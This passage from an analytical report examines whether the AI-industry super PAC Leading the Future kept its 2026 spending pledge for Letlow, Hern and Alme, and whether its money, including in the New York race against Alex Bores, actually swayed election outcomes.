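Bankhead won the Democratic primary with 44% of the vote to Neill's 33%. She had raised only $24,000 by mid-May. In late June, Progressive Vet PAC stopped supporting her, saying that a Democrat did "not have a viable path" in November. That could have helped Bodnar, who already had the support of two former Democratic senators, Max Baucus and Jon Tester. Bankhead refused to withdraw. In July she said she had heard that members of the state party's board were supporting Bodnar instead of her.

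The race attracted less outside money than Montana's other recent Senate elections. Ambarian (2026) wrote in September, in *More outside groups getting involved in Montana U.S. Senate race*, that outside groups had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on advertising in those elections and that this one had been "much quieter so far". A few hundred thousand dollars from American Mission would therefore have been easier to notice there than in Louisiana.

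Alme won the seat, defeating Bodnar and Bankhead in a race that KPAX's *Republican Kurt Alme wins Montana US Senate race* (2026) described as four-way. The Associated Press's *Republican Kurt Alme wins election to U.S. Senate from Montana* (2026) reported his victory early on November 4, the day after the vote.

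## Was the pledge kept, and did the money change the results?

Leading the Future came close to spending the $2 million it pledged, but only if ads that ran after the primaries count. By the end of November, American Mission had reported spending about $1.65 million for Letlow and Hern, or 82% of the pledge. If the anonymous tracker's $286,000 entry for Alme is right, the total was about $1.93 million, or 97%.

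| Candidate | Reported before winning the nomination | Reported afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Letlow, Louisiana | $667,000 | $506,000 | $1,173,000 |
| Kevin Hern, Oklahoma | $221,000 | $253,000 | $474,000 |
| Kurt Alme, Montana | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total without the Alme entry** | **$888,000** | **$759,000** | **$1,647,000** |
| Alme, unconfirmed entry of June 19 | $0 | $286,000 | $286,000 |
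| **Total with the Alme entry** | **$888,000** | **$1,045,000** | **$1,933,000** |

Whether Leading the Future kept its pledge depends partly on what it promised. Fox News first described the group's investments in "upcoming Senate and House primaries", but then wrote that the $2 million was for "Senate races". The group's reported spending equals 44% of the pledge if it covered only the nomination contests, and at least 82% if it covered the whole campaign.

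The higher figure includes the autumn money for Letlow, which may not have been part of the pledge. Her general election turned out to be close, and American Mission might have spent $506,000 on it even without Leading the Future's announcement in May. FEC reports don't link payments to earlier promises.

Leading the Future also said it would spend $1.5 million immediately. By July 2, five to seven weeks after the announcement, American Mission had reported spending $1.14 million (76% of that sum), or $1.43 million (95%) with the Alme entry. That is fairly close, although $253,000 of the reported spending was spent on Hern after he had won his primary.

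The group may have spent as much as it promised despite the remaining gap. Its nonprofit could have paid for advertising that isn't reported as independent expenditures, and American Mission may have counted polling or overheads towards the pledge. However, nobody has shown that such spending closed the gap.

### The group's other pledges

Leading the Future made several similar announcements in 2026 and has a good record of following through on them. The reported amounts below come mostly from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, whose log ends on June 22.

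| Announced | For | Pledged | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Clay Fuller, Georgia | $500,000 | $687,000 |
| April | Jim Kingston, Georgia; Aaron Flint, Montana; Chris McGowan, Iowa | $1,500,000 | $1,550,000 to $1,837,000 |
| May | House primaries in California and Washington | $750,000 | $824,000 |
| May | Letlow, Alme and Hern | $2,000,000 | $1,647,000 to $1,933,000 |

The California and Washington figure combines $260,000 for Jay Obernolte with $564,000 for Amanda McKinney. It is based on the assumption that the group meant these two races, and the Obernolte filing may be from shortly before the announcement.

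The April pledge is the most useful comparison. American Mission spent $960,000 on Kingston and either $590,000 or $877,000 on Flint, depending on the tracker, which passed $1.5 million in total. But the log contains no payment for McGowan, the third candidate the group had named. The group appears to have met its total while leaving out a candidate, as it may have done with Alme. Its announcements are therefore a better guide to how much it will spend than to which candidates will benefit.

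No campaign finance rule requires a super PAC to spend the money it announces. Alme could hardly enforce the pledge as a contract either, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and a bargain over advertisements would break the ban on coordination. The main penalty for breaking such a pledge is that politicians take the next one less seriously.

### The three nominations

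American Mission's money could have decided Letlow's runoff only if it was many times more effective than the other advertising for her. She won by 43,411 votes, and American Mission supplied about 12% of the known money on her side. If every dollar spent for her worked equally well, that 12% could account for the whole margin only if all the advertising for her together improved her margin by about 375,000 votes. That was impossible, because Letlow received 180,002 votes, and even winning every one of them from Fleming would have improved her margin by only about 360,000.

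The effect looks modest under a more realistic assumption. If all the advertising for Letlow improved her margin by 40,000 votes, a large gain in an election with 316,593 voters, American Mission's share would be about 4,600 votes. She would still have won comfortably without them.

The best argument that the money changed the result comes from the polls. Letlow trailed by five points in a JMC Analytics poll less than a week before she won by almost 14, and American Mission was advertising in those last days. But its June 25 payment was only $88,913, and a much bigger spender was also supporting her. Polls had disagreed by 14 points or more in May, when nothing comparable was happening, so an error in the JMC poll is more likely than a 19-point shift in five days.

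The advertising is even less likely to have changed the result of Hern's primary. He led by 33 points in a poll taken a week before American Mission's advertising appeared, and won by 56. He avoided a runoff by about 75,700 votes. To have made that difference, American Mission would have needed to win over that many of his opponents' voters for less than $3 each. His share of decided voters did not rise after the poll, so there was no late surge to attribute to the advertising.

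No spending in Montana before the primary has been confirmed. The announcement alone cannot have scared off challengers to Alme, because candidate filing had already closed in March.

Three wins by favourites are weak evidence that the money helped. If American Mission's help raised each candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, the chance of three wins would rise from 73% to 86%. Someone who initially thought the money was equally likely to have helped this much or done nothing should, after seeing three wins, raise the chance that it helped from 50% to 54%.

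### Letlow's narrow win in November

The money had a better chance of changing the result in Louisiana's general election, where Letlow beat Jamie Davis by 25,950 votes out of almost 1.5 million. American Mission's $506,000 came to about $20 per vote of her margin, or $39 for each of the roughly 13,000 people who would have had to switch sides for her to lose.

The race was so close that advertising on that scale might have decided it, but there is no particular evidence that it did. Any other large group that supported Letlow could also claim to have made the difference. The association with the AI industry might also have lost her votes, since Davis was campaigning for a moratorium on data centers, but only if voters knew who had paid for the advertisements.

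### What research on advertising suggests

Political scientists have tested campaign advertising by choosing at random who sees it, so that the results aren't skewed by groups' tendency to spend on likely winners. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. It found more scope for persuasion in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose their usual party.

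That evidence suggests American Mission's money was more likely to work in the Louisiana runoff and the Oklahoma primary than in November. But an average of zero can hide small effects, and a small effect could change the result of a race decided by less than two points. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that advertising did affect results, based partly on differences in advertising between neighbouring counties in separate television markets. The effects were much larger in Senate races and other contests below the presidency than in presidential races.

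The timing of advertising also matters. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the governor of Texas. They randomly assigned the start date and volume of television advertising in each market, and interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements had a strong effect that soon faded. By this standard, American Mission's late June spending on Letlow was well timed, but its July payment for Hern came too early, four months before the election.

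Trump's endorsement is harder to study because nobody assigns it at random. He often supports candidates who are already ahead, as Hern was in March, so his candidates' win rate overstates his influence. He also endorsed Letlow before she entered the race, so her standing in the race before and after the endorsement can't be compared.

Even so, his endorsement explains the three nominations better than American Mission's money. The anonymous tracker logged no American Mission spending for the Trump-endorsed challengers who beat Thomas Massie and John Cornyn that May, so a Trump-endorsed candidate could evidently win a difficult primary without the group's help.

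### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future faced a harder test in Manhattan, where it opposed Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in his bid for the Democratic nomination for an open House seat in a safely Democratic district. The group's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent about $8 million against him, while a rival network of groups favouring more AI safeguards spent about $19 million for him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

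Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC did most of the spending in support of Bores. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts its spending at $13 million. A separate super PAC, Dream NYC, had spent more than $1.7 million before the vote. Its largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety, according to *'I got crushed'* (Wieder).

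The messages in this race discussed AI, unlike most of the network's advertising. Think Big tried to make Bores look untrustworthy on the subject by pointing out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, had spent $100,000 on him in 2022. In one ad, it asked whether that was "who should be shaping AI safety for our kids". Public First's network presented the RAISE Act as the main reason to vote for Bores.

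Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote on June 23. Leading the Future had opposed Bores and got the result it wanted, even though his side had more than twice as much AI money.

Lasher also benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Together with Think Big's money, that made about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, almost as much as the AI groups spent for Bores. The race was therefore not a clear victory for the smaller budget. Lasher had also been the favourite, according to Rogelberg. The spending on the two sides may have cancelled out, leaving the expected winner in front.

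Some of the group's critics think its attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The publicity probably did help Bores, a little-known legislator, raise money and attract attention. But he also had $19 million of support, and little-known candidates often rise in the polls once a campaign begins, so his improvement cannot be attributed to the backlash alone.

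The result did little for Leading the Future's policy goals, because the winner, Lasher, supported AI safety laws. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future may have had narrower objections to Bores. CNBC reports that the group supported the version of the RAISE Act that became law, after Governor Kathy Hochul secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. The group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. It may also have cared more about frightening other politicians than about the seat. The day before the vote, Molly White pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law.

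If the aim was deterrence, the early signs were poor. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won the vote for a state Senate seat that week after months of criticising AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. Leading the Future itself may have had doubts. Encode AI republished a news report in which a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to mount another negative campaign of this kind. The source was anonymous, but the group later reported no comparable spending against any other candidate, which fits the account.

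### Harder tests in other states

The Manhattan race was unusual because it pitted two AI networks against each other. In other races, the better test of the effect of Leading the Future's money was whether its candidates won when they were not clear favourites.

The AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois's March primaries, according to Fortune (2026). In the Democratic races, Think Big spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won.

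By CNBC's count, no Republican backed by the group had lost a nomination as of July 9. Several had won crowded contests for open seats, where outside money is most likely to make a difference. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission had spent $747,000 on Chris Gober by late February, and the paper credited it with "helping" three Texas candidates to win. That is plausible for a House primary with many little-known candidates, but no one has estimated how the three would have done without American Mission's help.

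Losing candidates sometimes credit the group with more influence than the results support. Al Olszewski, who lost Montana's House primary to Flint, told Wieder that a grassroots candidate could not compete with $877,000 in advertising. But Flint won by 30 points and also had the support of Trump and the retiring congressman. The advertising probably widened the margin, but even without it Olszewski would have had to do far better to win.

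The Republican side's most expensive loss came in November, in South Carolina's Senate race. American Mission and the network's committee for supporters of data centers, Building the Future, spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, according to Citation Needed. This was more than two and a half times the pledge to Letlow, Alme and Hern. Graham lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", as Stan reports.

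Graham, a Republican in a conservative state, lost that autumn despite several million dollars in support, though she might have lost by more without it. The same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Letlow won by less than two points in similar conditions, with far less of the group's money.

### The overall win record

CNBC's July count is still the clearest for Leading the Future alone, and works out to 25 wins in 26 settled primaries, or 96%. Counting the defeat of Bores as another win makes it 26 out of 27.

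Counting Bores's defeat as a success requires a broad definition of winning, because the winner shared his views on AI regulation. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*, part of Citation Needed's tracker, uses such a definition. It marks a goal as achieved when a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost. Under that rule, a small payment to a safe incumbent counts as much as an $8 million campaign in a close race.

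The record is worse when measured in dollars instead of candidates. White's *Election results* combines the AI and cryptocurrency groups' spending on primaries for 88 seats. The groups achieved their goal in 80, or 91%, failed in four and had mixed results in the other four. But only 72% of their $133.8 million was spent on the winning side, because they spent more on average in the races they lost.

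A partial calculation for Leading the Future supports the same conclusion. By early December its committees had reported $37.6 million of independent expenditures. They spent at least $7.1 million of this, or 19%, supporting three candidates who did not reach Congress: Graham, Jackson and Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina. They spent another $8.2 million opposing Bores. If his defeat does not count as a success, at least 41% of the money failed to achieve its purpose.

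Buckhout's campaign also shows that winning a primary doesn't guarantee a seat. After the March primaries, Axios reported in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) that the group had won all three of its Republican contests and had "all but" guaranteed itself three new allies in Congress. Buckhout was one of the three, but she lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI rules, had spent $612,000 against her.

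The rival network's record is another reason to doubt that a high win rate measures influence. By July, Public First's network had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. The two networks disagreed about AI regulation, but both could report near-perfect records because they mostly supported candidates already likely to win. Both backed Hern, who won. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress similarly told Rogelberg that AI groups usually back incumbents, who overwhelmingly win.

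Leading the Future celebrated in March, telling Axios that it was "proud to back three successful candidates". Josh Vlasto was more reserved when asked about Bores's defeat, saying only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result, but it may also have wanted to avoid drawing more attention to an unpopular campaign.

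After the November election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had an obvious interest in that interpretation, and some of its own candidates had also lost. White reports that Public First's network spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in Alabama, who won his primary but lost the general election. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

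Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was a less predictable critic, because OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. In October, before the results were known, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
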